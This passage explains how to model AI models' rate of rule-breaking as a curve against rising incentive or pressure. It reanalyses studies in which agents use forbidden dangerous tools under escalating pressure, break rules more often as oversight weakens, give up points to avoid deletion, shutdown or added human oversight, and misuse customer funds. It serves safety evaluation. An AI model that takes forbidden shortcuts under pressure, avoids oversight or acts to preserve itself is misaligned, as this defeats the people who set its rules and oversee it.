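A low rate at the top of the scale does not prove that there is a ceiling. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts errors as lapses only if they persist where the curve has levelled off, because errors at the easiest level tested may just mean that the range was too narrow. Model B cheats in 28% of runs at level 10, but its rate is still rising there, so the data don't show where it would level off. With only a few levels, a gentle slope with no ceiling may fit about as well as a steep slope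 with a low ceiling. The study of lapses therefore kept the extra parameters only when they improved the fit enough to justify the added complexity. A curve that rises and then falls, like Gemini's response to fines, needs a different shape, such as the bilogistic curve in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*.

### Measuring scatter when the outcome is yes or no

When a biologist fits a line to the head heights of water fleas, the residual variance measures how far individual animals lie from the line. It can be large or small wherever the line is, so it has to be estimated separately. Yes-or-no data don't need this separate estimate, because the probability of a yes determines the variance. If Model A cheats with probability 0.29 at level 6, the variance of single runs is 0.29 × 0.71, or about 0.21.

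The logistic equation can also describe each run by a hidden score, which is the log-odds plus a random draw. The model cheats if the score is above zero. The draw always has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, which only sets the unit of measurement. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used this form to analyse more than 30,000 runs of AI agents on standard tests. The data rarely included repeated runs of the same task with the same model and scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), so the analysis could not separate the effect of a particular combination of task, model and scaffold from chance.

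To measure scatter, an engineer needs to run each scenario several times. Suppose a model cheats in 80 of 200 scenarios, each run once. It may have a 40% chance of cheating in every scenario, or it may always cheat in those 80 and never in the other 120. Single runs can't distinguish these cases. If the engineer instead runs 20 scenarios ten times each, a model with a 40% chance in every scenario would mostly cheat between two and six times per scenario. In the other case, the model would cheat all ten times in about eight scenarios and never in the rest.

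For scatter to be a trait of a model, the equation must also let it differ between models. The analyst can replace the shared scenario effect *u<sub>k</sub>* with *u<sub>mk</sub>*, the effect of scenario *k* on model *m*. A model's scatter is the standard deviation of its effects across scenarios, *s*. If Model A has an *s* of 2, it cheats at level 6 in 29% of runs in a typical scenario, 75% in a scenario one standard deviation more tempting, and 5% in a scenario one standard deviation less tempting. The analyst can add a term for different wordings of one scenario in the same way.

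### Averaging over scenarios flattens the curve

Combining all scenarios into one percentage per pressure level and fitting a curve to those percentages gives too shallow a slope. Suppose Model A faces two scenarios, and its log-odds of cheating are 2 above its usual curve in the first and 2 below in the second. The slope in each is 0.50. At level 0, Model A cheats in 13.1% of runs in the first scenario and 0.3% in the second, for an average of 6.7%. At level 10, the rates are 96% and 29%, for an average of 62%. Converting those averages back into log-odds gives −2.63 and 0.51, so the fitted slope is only 0.31.

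The slope shrinks because the two scenarios do most of their climbing at different levels. The average curve spreads the climb over the whole range, so it is gentler than either. When scenario effects follow a bell curve, there is a convenient approximation, which Jansen, Beunckens and colleagues, in *Analyzing Incomplete Discrete Longitudinal Clinical Trial Data*, give for patients rather than scenarios:

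*slope of the averaged curve ≈ slope within a scenario / √(1 + 0.346s²)*

The constant 0.346 is the square of 16√3/(15π). When *s* is 2, √(1 + 0.346*s*²) is 1.54, so a slope of 0.50 appears to be 0.32. The intercept shrinks by the same factor, which raises Model A's apparent baseline from 2% to about 7%. The threshold is the ratio of the two, so it stays at 7.8.

Two models with the same slope within every scenario can therefore appear to differ in incentive-sensitivity just because one has more scatter. If both slopes are 0.50, a model with no scatter would keep that slope, while one with an *s* of 2 would seem to have a slope of 0.32. An analyst who fitted only the averaged curves would report a model-by-incentive interaction that does not exist within any scenario.

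A company that wants to predict how many incidents will occur across a mixture of tasks still needs the averaged curve, provided the test has the same mixture. The slope within a scenario is better for predicting the effect of a tighter deadline on one task. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports both kinds of result. The study ran an AI system 20 times on each medical case. It gave plain percentages across cases, but tested the effect of each condition with a regression that had a separate intercept for each case.

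### Sensitivity or noise?

A shallow slope can also mean that a model chooses more randomly. Language models write by repeatedly picking the next piece of text from a list of probabilities, and a setting called sampling temperature controls how often they pick unlikely pieces. A temperature of *T* divides the log-odds between any two options by *T*. If cheating depended on a single such pick, Model A's curve would be:

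*log-odds = (−3.89 + 0.50x) / T*

A temperature of 1 gives the original curve. At a temperature of 2, the slope falls to 0.25 and the baseline rises to about 13%. At 0.5, the slope is 1.00 and the baseline is about 0.04%. The weights, the incentive and the threshold of 7.8 stay the same, but an engineer looking only at the slope would conclude that Model A was four times as sensitive at a temperature of 0.5 as at 2.

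Real decisions involve many picks, so the relation is less tidy. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* had GPT-4o choose among insurance claims at five temperatures from 0 to 1.5. It estimated how consistently the model chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The probability that this sensitivity fell as the temperature rose was above 99%. But sensitivity was nearly the same at 0.3 and 0.7, whereas the simple formula predicts that it would more than halve. At a temperature of 0, the formula predicts an infinitely steep slope, but the estimate was about 70.

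GPT-4o's choices also depended on how the prompt presented the probabilities. With the temperature held at 0, the estimate was about 41 when the prompt stated the probabilities as numbers instead of leaving GPT-4o to infer them from descriptions. But we can't tell from the estimate alone whether GPT-4o gave less weight to expected utility or applied it less consistently. Perception researchers face the same ambiguity and usually interpret the slope as noise. For example, *Bayesian hierarchical models and prior elicitation for fitting psychometric functions* (2023) interprets a steeper slope as a more precise observer.

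Using the same temperature for every model removes one cause of false differences, but some models may still be noisier than others because they assign less extreme probabilities at the same setting. An engineer can get a rough idea of a model's noise by giving it harmless choices on a similar scale, such as picking the cheaper of two suppliers when neither breaks a rule. If Model B is also erratic in these choices, its shallow slope is only weak evidence that it resists incentives to cheat.

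### How many runs are enough

The standard error of a log-odds estimate from *n* runs of one prompt is approximately:

*standard error = 1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))*

With 200 runs, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is 0.14 at a rate of 50% but about 0.5 at a rate of 2%, where the estimate depends on only four cheating runs. The 95% interval for the 2% rate stretches from about 0.8% to 5%. To estimate that rate as precisely in log-odds as a 50% rate, the engineer would need about 2,550 runs instead of 200. Low baseline rates therefore take many runs to measure well, and an error in the baseline also affects the slope.

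If a model never cheats in the sample, its estimated log-odds are minus infinity and the formula fails, but the data still set an upper limit on the true rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cheating in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. No cheating in 200 runs is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. Suppose the same model cheats in 20% of runs at level 5. If we treat that 20% as exact, the slope must be at least 0.56 per level. The data set no upper limit on the slope, though a statistical program may still report a single enormous value.

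These calculations are for one prompt. To describe scenarios in general, the engineer needs more scenarios, because rerunning the old ones soon stops helping. With an *s* of 2 and ten scenarios, the average log-odds has a standard error of at least 0.63, even if each scenario is run a million times. Hardy and colleagues found a similar limit in tests of ability. In their data, unlimited new tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the tests used too few scaffolds.

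The slope is easier to estimate than the baseline if the engineer uses the same scenarios at every pressure level. A scenario that raises cheating equally at all levels then doesn't change the difference between levels. If different scenarios appear at different levels, the extra cheating caused by a tempting scenario at level 8 looks like an effect of the incentive.

### Shrinkage

A mixed-effects model doesn't take each AI model's raw slope at face value. It pulls the slopes towards the group average, and it pulls harder on the ones with less data. This is called shrinkage or partial pooling, and in the simplest case it works as follows:

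*adjusted slope = w × own slope + (1 − w) × average slope*

*w = variance of true slopes / (variance of true slopes + squared standard error)*

Suppose true slopes have an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and one model has a raw slope of 0.70. If the standard error of that slope is 0.05, *w* is 0.9 and the adjusted slope is 0.66. If the standard error is 0.30, *w* is 0.2 and the adjusted slope is 0.38. The adjustment is reasonable because an extreme result from a few runs is often partly luck. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends this approach for AI evaluations, particularly when each evaluation has fewer than 20 data points.

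Shrinkage can also hide a real outlier. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested nine groups of language-model evaluation data for an effect of truncation. Analysed separately, six groups had effects close enough to zero to dismiss and three were undecided. After partial pooling, all nine effects could be dismissed. Pooling settles the question efficiently if the three undecided groups are like the others, but it makes any exception among them harder to notice. An engineer looking for the one dangerous model in ten should therefore report the raw slopes alongside the adjusted ones.

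Adjusted slopes are also poor data for a second analysis, such as a test of whether larger models are more sensitive to incentives. Brommer, Kontiainen and Pietiäinen (2012), in *Selection on plasticity of seasonal life-history traits*, criticise this practice as "stats-on-stats" because it treats uncertain estimates as if they were measurements. In their study of 361 female Ural owls, they estimated the birds' slopes and the link between slope and breeding success in a single statistical model, so that the estimate of the link reflected the uncertainty in the slopes. An AI study could estimate slopes and their link to model size together in the same way.

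### A handful of models

Calculating *w* requires knowing how much true slopes vary between models, which is hard to estimate precisely from a few models. Even with exact slopes for five models, a 95% interval for the standard deviation in the wider population of models would run from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With ten models, it would run from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. In practice, the slopes are estimated with error and the models are related, so the uncertainty is larger.

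The software may also return a variance of exactly zero, as if all models had the same slope, only because there is too little data. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of how well language models grade short answers, refitted its most detailed statistical model with Bayesian methods to avoid false confidence from such estimates. These methods combine the data with a prior, a stated assumption about which values are plausible before seeing the data. Hardy and colleagues used priors for the same reason, noting that variance estimates are especially unstable near the floor and ceiling.

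A prior prevents absurd results, but with so few models it may largely determine the answer. *Free Energy Heuristics* uses a prior that allows differences between models of around 1 in log-odds. One example in *HiBayES*, a comparison of two models, uses a prior a tenth as wide. Thousands of runs are enough to outweigh either prior about one model's performance, but not enough to estimate how much models in general vary when the study includes only two. With five or ten models, it is safer to estimate a separate slope for each, compare the slopes directly, and make no claim about the variance among models in general.

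Biologists have reached similar conclusions with far larger samples. In *Quantifying Glucocorticoid Plasticity Using Reaction Norm Approaches*, a review of stress-hormone research, Malkoc, Mentesana and colleagues (2021) warn that estimating differences in slope requires large samples, and that estimating the correlation between intercepts and slopes requires even larger ones. They found only seven studies that had used suitable methods to test for differences in hormonal slopes, and four of the seven detected such differences.

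### When scatter grows with pressure

Assuming that scatter is the same at every level can also produce false differences in slope. Ramakers, Visser and Gienapp (2019), in *Quantifying individual variation in reaction norms*, tested this with simulated animals whose behaviour became more variable as the environment changed. The animals' true slopes were almost identical. In some sets of simulations, a model that assumed constant residual variance found significant differences in slope well over 20% of the time, compared with the 5% or so expected from a sound test. Each animal had only a few observations, so animals with unusual values where behaviour was most variable appeared to have unusual slopes.

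They then analysed when great tits laid their eggs in warmer and colder springs. At Hoge Veluwe in the Netherlands, with records from 3,028 females, the estimated variance in slopes was 0.168 when they assumed constant residual variance and 0.034 when they let it change between groups of years. The best model included no differences in slope. On the island of Vlieland, the females differed in slope under every version of the analysis, although the estimated variance ranged from 0.96 to 1.89. Wrongly assuming constant residual variance can therefore make individuals appear to differ in slope, but strong differences remain after the assumption is corrected.

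In AI data, the equivalent is scatter across scenarios that increases with pressure. A mild deadline may affect all scenarios similarly, while a severe one may lead to cheating on code but not on expense claims. If each model faces its own small set of scenarios, chance differences between the sets at high pressure will look like differences in slope. Giving every model the same scenarios helps, as does letting *s* differ between low and high pressure. But estimating a separate *s* for each of the 11 levels would probably be excessive, because Ramakers and colleagues found that too many separate variances made slope estimates less precise when data were scarce.

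### Where the scale has its zero

Researchers may want to know whether models with low baselines also tend to have shallow slopes. Model A has the lower intercept and the steeper slope, so for this pair the relationship is negative. But the intercepts depend on which level counts as 0, and some programs change that. The program Brommer and colleagues used sets the average level to 0 and the lowest level to −1. On that scale, Model A's intercept is −1.39 and Model B's is −1.69. Model A now has both the higher intercept and the steeper slope, so the relationship is positive even though the curves haven't changed.

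Mitchell and Houslay (2020), in *Context-dependent trait covariances*, give the general rule for straight lines. Moving the zero to level *x* changes the covariance between intercepts and slopes, which has the same sign as their correlation, to:

*new covariance = old covariance + x × variance of slopes*

For example, suppose intercepts have a standard deviation of 1, slopes have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the correlation between them is −0.5 when the zero point of the pressure scale is set at no pressure. Moving the zero point to level 5 changes the correlation to +0.5, and moving it to level 2.5 makes the correlation exactly zero. A claim that "better-behaved models are more sensitive to incentives" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the pressure level at which the models are better behaved. Zero pressure is a natural choice if it means there is no incentive at all, but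 not if it is only the mildest prompt on the list.

### Curves or separate rates

Mitchell and Houslay also compare the reaction norm with the character-state model, which treats behaviour in each environment as a separate trait and has no slope. At levels 0 and 10, the estimates would be log-odds of −3.89 and 1.11 for Model A and −2.44 and −0.94 for Model B, along with the correlation between the two levels across all the models in the study. For two environments, the approaches are mathematically equivalent. Model A's slope of 0.50 is the difference between its two values divided by 10, and its value at level 10 is the intercept plus ten times the slope.

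The character-state model becomes unwieldy as the number of levels grows. With 11 levels, it needs 66 variances and correlations to describe how AI models differ. A straight-line model needs only the variance of the intercepts, the variance of the slopes and their covariance, but these are sufficient only if the lines are straight in log-odds. The character-state model doesn't assume straight lines or require the levels to have an order, so it suits a study that compares a fine, a deadline and a threat of replacement.

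It also draws attention to whether a model's behaviour at one level predicts its behaviour at another, which a buyer is likely to ask. In the example with a correlation of −0.5, log-odds at no pressure correlate at 0.5 with log-odds at level 5 and at 0 with log-odds at level 10. A test without pressure would then not help predict which models cheat most under the strongest pressure. Mitchell and Houslay cite a study of guppies in which the correlation between measurements of a single behaviour with and without a simulated predator was as low as 0.42.

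Researchers who concentrate on slopes may neglect the behaviour itself. Natural selection often acts on what an animal does in a given environment, and the slope is only the difference between its behaviour in two environments. The same objection applies to AI. A company that only uses a model under tight deadlines can measure the model's cheating rate under those conditions with fewer tests than it would need to estimate a curve. A slope is worth estimating when it helps predict behaviour in untested situations.

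### What would make the slope a stable trait

A model can have an accurately measured slope that describes only one set of prompts. Calling incentive-sensitivity a stable trait requires more, beginning with repeatability. The engineer can estimate every model's slope on several independent sets of scenarios and calculate:

*repeatability of the slope = variance between models / (variance between models + variance between sets for the same model)*

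If true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.15 across models, and each model's estimates vary by the same amount from set to set, the repeatability is 0.5. Averaging three sets for each model would raise it to 0.75. Repeatability may be low because each model's slope changes from set to set, or because the models differ little from one another. Malkoc and colleagues list the repeatability of hormonal slopes among the questions that biologists still need to study.

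Repeatability also depends on what varies between the sets. Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 when they ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold by performance, but 0.15 to 0.84 when they ranked the underlying models, whose order should hold under other scaffolds. A slope could likewise be highly repeatable in one conversational format but unreliable once the model has tools.

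Models must also keep their rank order across settings. If Model A is more sensitive than Model B to deadlines in coding tasks, it should also be more sensitive in expense claims. The sizes of the slopes may change, since a unit of pressure is unlikely to mean the same thing in both settings. With only a few models, the ranks can agree by chance. Three models will fall into the same order in both settings one time in six even if their slopes are unrelated.

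The most demanding requirement is prediction in new settings. The engineer fits the curves on some scenarios, uses them to predict cheating rates in others, and only then runs the new scenarios. The predictions have to be more accurate than those of a simpler baseline, which gives each model one number and assumes that pressure affects all models equally. If the baseline predicts as well, the differences in slope have added nothing useful, even if they were statistically significant in the original data.

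## What happens when the incentive is raised step by step?

Sehwag and colleagues ran an experiment close to the engineer's on twelve models. In their benchmark, PropensityBench, each model works as an agent that acts by calling tools (functions that the surrounding software runs on request). Each of the 979 scenarios gives the agent a job, a task and two tools that are supposed to finish the task. One tool is safe, and the other is a forbidden shortcut that uses a dangerous capability in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security or self-proliferation (AI systems copying themselves or gathering resources without permission). Both tools are simulated, so nothing harmful happens, but the instructions include an explicit warning about the damage the shortcut would do.

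Every correct call to the safe tool returns an error, and the agent learns that the fault is in the software behind the tool. The forbidden tool always works, and using it ends the run. If the agent hasn't used the forbidden tool after 12 turns, or gives up sooner, it receives a message pressuring it to finish and gets up to 12 more turns. There are twelve such messages, so a run can last 156 turns.

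Each run uses one of six kinds of pressure: time, money, threats to the agent itself, offers of power, shrinking resources, or weakening oversight. Sehwag and colleagues call weakening oversight "evaluation awareness", but it concerns how likely anyone is to notice a violation, which is *q* in the formula for an incentive. The sender also becomes more important, from an automated system at the first message to a board member at the twelfth. One pass through the benchmark runs every scenario with each of the six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 runs, and the published rates are averages of three passes.

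When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models correctly answered no in more than 99% of scenarios.

### Similar baselines, different endpoints

The table shows how often each model used the forbidden tool before any pressure message, and how often it had used it by the end of the twelfth message. The shift is the difference between the two rates in log-odds. A higher resilience score is supposed to mean a model withstands more pressure.

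| Model | Before any message | By the twelfth message | Shift in log-odds | Resilience score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
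| o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Without pressure messages, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B all used the forbidden tool in between 3.6% and 4.9% of runs, so they would have seemed about equally safe in a test that didn't apply pressure. By the twelfth message, Claude Sonnet 4 had used the tool in 12.2% of runs and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 77.8%.

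One number per model is not enough, because the shifts in log-odds range from 0.8 to 4.5 instead of being about the same. Chance would produce far less variation. Even if the six runs of each scenario counted as a single observation, the standard error of a 3.7% baseline would be only about 0.17 in log-odds.

Some of the curves also cross. o3-mini starts at 15.6%, more than three times GPT-4o's rate, but ends at 33.2%, while GPT-4o ends at 46.1%. GPT-4o overtakes o3-mini at about the sixth message, an estimate that comes from multiplying these final rates by the level-by-level shares in the benchmark's appendix. Gemini 2.0 Flash overtakes o3-mini at the first message, when its rate is about 31% and o3-mini's is 18%.

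The kind of pressure mattered less on average than the choice of model. Across the twelve models, the final rate ranged only from 42.8% for offers of power to 49.0% for money. Individual models varied more. GPT-4o's rate was 55.2% when oversight weakened and 35.7% when the agent itself was threatened, while Claude Sonnet 4's ranged from 7.2% for offers of power to 17.3% for shrinking resources. The design probably makes the six kinds of pressure look more alike than they are, because every message also mentions a deadline and the safe tool fails in every run.

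Newer models have since superseded all twelve, so these figures are useful mainly as evidence about response curves.

### Renaming the forbidden tool

The rates in the table come from scenarios in which the forbidden tool had an alarming name. Sehwag and colleagues also ran the scenarios with a bland name, keeping the tool's function and the warning in the instructions the same. With the bland name, o4-mini's final rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 12.2% to 47.1%. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate hardly changed, from 77.8% to 78.6%. Sehwag and colleagues call this "shallow alignment", because the models seem to have relied on the name more than on the stated consequences.

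Most of the increase with the bland name was there before any pressure. According to the appendix, 56% of o4-mini's violations with that name came before the first message, which implies a baseline of about 33%, compared with 7.8% for the alarming name. Its log-odds then rose by about 1.1, not much more than the 0.8 in the table. Claude Sonnet 4's baseline rose from 3.6% to about 21%, but its log-odds rose by similar amounts with both names, about 1.2 with the bland one and 1.3 with the alarming one.

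The same calculation for all twelve models puts their shifts in nearly the same order under both names, with a rank correlation of about 0.97 (1 would mean an identical order). Some shifts changed in size. GPT-4o's, for example, fell from 2.9 to about 1.9. Although the new name changed the baselines a great deal, it had very little effect on how sensitive the models were relative to one another. This gives some support for treating sensitivity as a property of the model, but the support is weak because the scenarios and messages were the same both times.

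### A curve that cannot fall

In PropensityBench, using the forbidden tool ends the run, so a model's violation rate at the fifth message includes every violation up to that point. This cumulative rate can't fall the way Gemini 3 Flash's did when the fines grew large. If a model became more careful under severe pressure, its curve would only flatten at the end.

The agent also has the whole conversation in its context, so by the twelfth message it has read eleven others, taken perhaps dozens of turns and seen the safe tool fail many times. A rising curve could therefore reflect the strength of the latest message, the number of messages, or the agent's growing evidence that it can't complete the task honestly.

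PropensityBench's baseline already includes some pressure, because the safe tool is failing before the first message. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that blocking the official route alone made forbidden shortcuts far more common. PropensityBench therefore measures how models respond to added pressure when the safe tool already doesn't work. Its curves might be much flatter if the tool worked.

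Models can also reach the same message with different histories. An agent that gives up moves straight to the next message. GPT-4o gave up at 52.1% of levels, compared with 5.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the sixth message, the safe tool had probably failed on fewer turns for GPT-4o than for a model that kept trying.

More than 90% of GPT-4o's violations came immediately after a pressure message, with no further attempt at the safe tool, which suggests that the messages themselves matter. If repeated failure were the main cause, more violations should have come later, after more errors. The 90% figure should be read with some caution, because Sehwag and colleagues report a similar one for Qwen 3 8B, which committed three-quarters of its violations before any pressure message. So the count must either treat the original task instruction as a pressure message or leave out the baseline.

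A better design would start a fresh conversation at each level and present the levels in random order. An easier check would be to send twelve messages that apply no pressure and see how far the curve rises. The scenarios already include neutral messages that could be used for this.

### Why Claude Sonnet 4 gets a low resilience score

The resilience score is the average level at which a model first used the forbidden tool, counting only the runs in which it did. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 1.8, below the average of 2.5, and Sehwag and colleagues group it with Gemini 2.5 Pro as a model whose safety training fails at low pressure. But the score excludes the 88% of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4 never used the tool. GPT-4o has the highest score, 5.8, although it used the tool almost four times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.

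The resilience score can improve when a model commits more violations. If Claude Sonnet 4 had given in at the twelfth message in another 10% of runs, its score would have risen from 1.8 to about 6.4, the best in the table.

The appendix's level-by-level figures give the percentage of each model's own violations that had happened by each level, so every model reaches 100% at the twelfth message, however few violations it had. Claude Sonnet 4's figures climb steeply because most of its few violations came early.

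Medical researchers face the same difficulty when some patients in a trial never relapse. They calculate a hazard, which is the chance of an event at a given time among those who have not yet had it. For PropensityBench, the hazard at message *k* is:

*h<sub>k</sub> = runs with a first violation at message k / runs with no violation before message k*

The numerator is the share of a model's violations that came at that message, multiplied by the model's final rate. For example, 22.3% of GPT-4o's violations came at the first message and its final rate was 46.1%, so the numerator is 10.3% of all runs. About 3.9% of runs had already ended by then, so the hazard is 10.3/96.1, or 10.7%. The table gives approximate hazards for the four models with similar baselines, and the share of runs in which each model never used the forbidden tool.

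| Model | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 | Message 6 | Message 12 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.8% | 2.1% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% | under 0.1% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 6.5% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.9% | 3.9% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.3% | 29.3% | 25.8% | 19.3% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 22% |

Claude Sonnet 4 now looks like the most resistant of the four models at every message except the second and third, where Qwen 2.5 32B's hazard is slightly lower. Claude Sonnet 4's hazard falls almost to zero as the pressure rises, which a cumulative curve can't show.

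For GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B, the biggest jump in the table comes at the mildest message. In the runs about time, that message puts the deadline more than six months away, which gives little reason to do something dangerous. Any reminder that the task was unfinished might have had the same effect, and the neutral messages could show whether it would. GPT-4o's hazard then rises from 2.0% at the second message to 5.9% at the sixth, which looks more like a graded response to pressure.

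The twelve messages have only nine strengths of pressure, because messages 8, 10 and 12 repeat the strength of the previous message and change only the sender's rank. From message 7 to message 12, GPT-4o's hazard is 5.3%, 3.7%, 4.4%, 3.2%, 5.2% and 3.9%. It falls each time the strength stays the same and rises each time the strength increases. o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash show the same pattern. The numbers of turns and failures only increase during a run, so they would not produce this pattern by themselves. These models therefore respond at least partly to the content of the messages, though they may be responding to new content rather than stronger content.

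### Runs that never fail

A falling hazard doesn't necessarily mean that a model becomes calmer. The scenarios in which it gives in easily drop out first, and the ones left are increasingly those in which it would never give in. Statisticians handle this with a model that has a separate parameter for the cases that never fail:

*share with no violation by message k = N + (1 − N) × (1 − h<sub>0</sub>)(1 − h<sub>1</sub>) … (1 − h<sub>k</sub>)*

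*N* is the share of runs in which the model would never use the forbidden tool, however high the pressure rose. The hazards, including *h<sub>0</sub>* for the period before the first message, now apply only to the remaining runs.

If *N* is the share of runs without a violation, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash differed mainly in how often they gave in at all. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in at some point in 12% of runs and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 78%. Within those runs, the two models gave in at a surprisingly similar pace once the messages began. The hazards at the first four messages were about 43%, 39%, 42% and 43% for Claude Sonnet 4, and 37%, 43%, 47% and 50% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

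The two models score 2.3 and 1.8 because the resilience score measures how soon a model gives in, counting only the cases where it does. The score is reasonable to report alongside *N*, but misleading without it.

The calculation works less well for GPT-4o, whose hazard was still 3.9% at the twelfth message. More messages would probably have produced more violations, so 54% is only an upper limit on *N*.

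An analyst with the original records could do better by estimating *N* and the hazards together, with separate terms for message strength, number of turns and number of errors. The slope would then be the effect of a stronger message on the hazard, adjusted for turns and errors.

### Trading points against pain

PropensityBench's messages combine several descriptions, so no single amount increases from one message to the next. Other experiments put a number on one payoff or penalty and start a new conversation for each value, so the measured response can fall as the value rises.

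The simplest test is the points-and-pain game in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and scores that many points, but picking 3 also brings stipulated pain. Nine models played it 50 times at each pain level from 1 to 10. All nine picked 3 every time when pain wasn't mentioned.

Six of the nine models became significantly less likely to pick 3 as the pain level rose. Each additional point of pain multiplied the odds of picking 3 by 0.06 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (slope −2.79) but by 0.90 for Llama 3.1 8B (slope −0.11). Only three of the six (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+) went from mostly picking 3 to mostly avoiding it. GPT-4o mini's slope was steep, but it already avoided the pain most of the time at level 1, so its threshold was below the bottom of the scale.

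Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every level, so their choices did not change as the penalty increased. The researchers suggest that training against harm may hide a graded response in these models. A milder penalty might have revealed one.

In a second version of the game, picking 2 brought pleasure. Five of the nine models responded to the amount, and two of them switched from mostly picking 3 to mostly picking 2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the steepest slope for pain, but its choices did not change with the amount of pleasure, so a single sensitivity score for it would average a very steep curve with a flat one.

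When the pain was described in words instead of numbers, some curves reversed. Command R+ began avoiding the pain as the description grew worse, but went back to picking 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play in about three-quarters of runs when the pain was "extremely intense" and in fewer than a tenth when it was "excruciating". A cumulative test would have missed both reversals. The most likely explanation for them is that these models did not rank the words in the same order as the researchers.

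*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* repeated the game with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. When pain was described in words, the model picked 3 in only 2 of 399 valid answers across all eight descriptions. Its rate was again at the limit, in this case close to zero, so it showed no graded response either.

### Deletion, shutdown and lost computing power

Stated pain is an odd incentive for a computer program. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) kept the game but replaced pain with things that could happen to an AI system: deletion, shutdown, less computing power, restricted capabilities and more human oversight. A sixth version offered free time for picking 2. They gave each outcome a strength from 0 to 10, with 0 meaning it wouldn't happen, and ran eight models 50 times at each strength.

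Of the 48 combinations of model and outcome, 23 had a statistically significant slope. Six of the eight models had at least one, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro had none. The paper reports 15 combinations with both a significant slope and a switching point (50% threshold) inside the scale, although its table lists 16. The table shows the switching points for negative outcomes, with a dash where the slope was not significant or the switching point lay outside the scale.

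| Outcome | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 3.9 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Shutdown | – | – | 0.5 | 3.0 | – |
| Less computing power | 2.3 | – | 6.6 | 1.4 | – |
| Restricted capabilities | 6.3 | – | 5.2 | 4.6 | – |
| More oversight | 7.3 | – | 8.5 | 3.8 | – |

In this game, a model's threshold for one threat is a poor guide to its threshold for another. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the quickest of the three models to give up points to avoid deletion, followed by GPT-4o and then Claude Sonnet 4.5. The order was reversed when the threat was a loss of computing power, with Gemini holding out much longer than GPT-4o.

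Claude Opus 4.1 always picked 3 when the strength of deletion was 0 and never when it was 1 or more, so its switching point of 0.5 is just the midpoint between those levels. It reacted to whether there was any deletion, and the amount made no difference. GPT-4o's fitted curve for shutdown has it picking 3 in only about 10% of runs even at a strength of 0, when there was supposedly no shutdown to avoid. Merely mentioning shutdown seems to have been enough to turn it away from 3.

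Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that coherent preferences are rare. Only five of the 48 combinations met their standard for a clear trade-off, and they class 22 as unstable, mostly because the rate moved up and down as the strength increased. That standard is probably too strict. The curve had to keep moving in one direction across all eleven levels, but with 50 runs per level, a true rise from 50% to 55% would look like a fall about three times in ten.

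They also tested whether the models were protecting their future scores, since a deleted model can't win any more points. If so, deletion would count as an incentive even in the strict sense. They added a sentence saying that this was the final round, which should have removed that reason to avoid deletion. The models' responses changed in ways that did not fit a purely strategic player, but 10 runs per level were too few to measure those changes precisely.

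### Misusing customers' money

Unlike these games, the scenario in *Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2024) involves breaking a rule. It is based on the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The model plays the head of a trading firm in trouble. A colleague asks to use customers' money to repay a loan, and the model can refuse, hand over half the money or hand over all of it. Biancotti and colleagues count handing over any of the money as misconduct.

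The experiment varied seven features of the story, including the expected profit, the regulations and the size of the loan. Each feature had three settings, which makes 2,187 combinations, and each model was tested 25 times on each combination. With every feature at its middle setting, the rate of misconduct ranged from 10% for o1-preview to 100% for GPT-4o.

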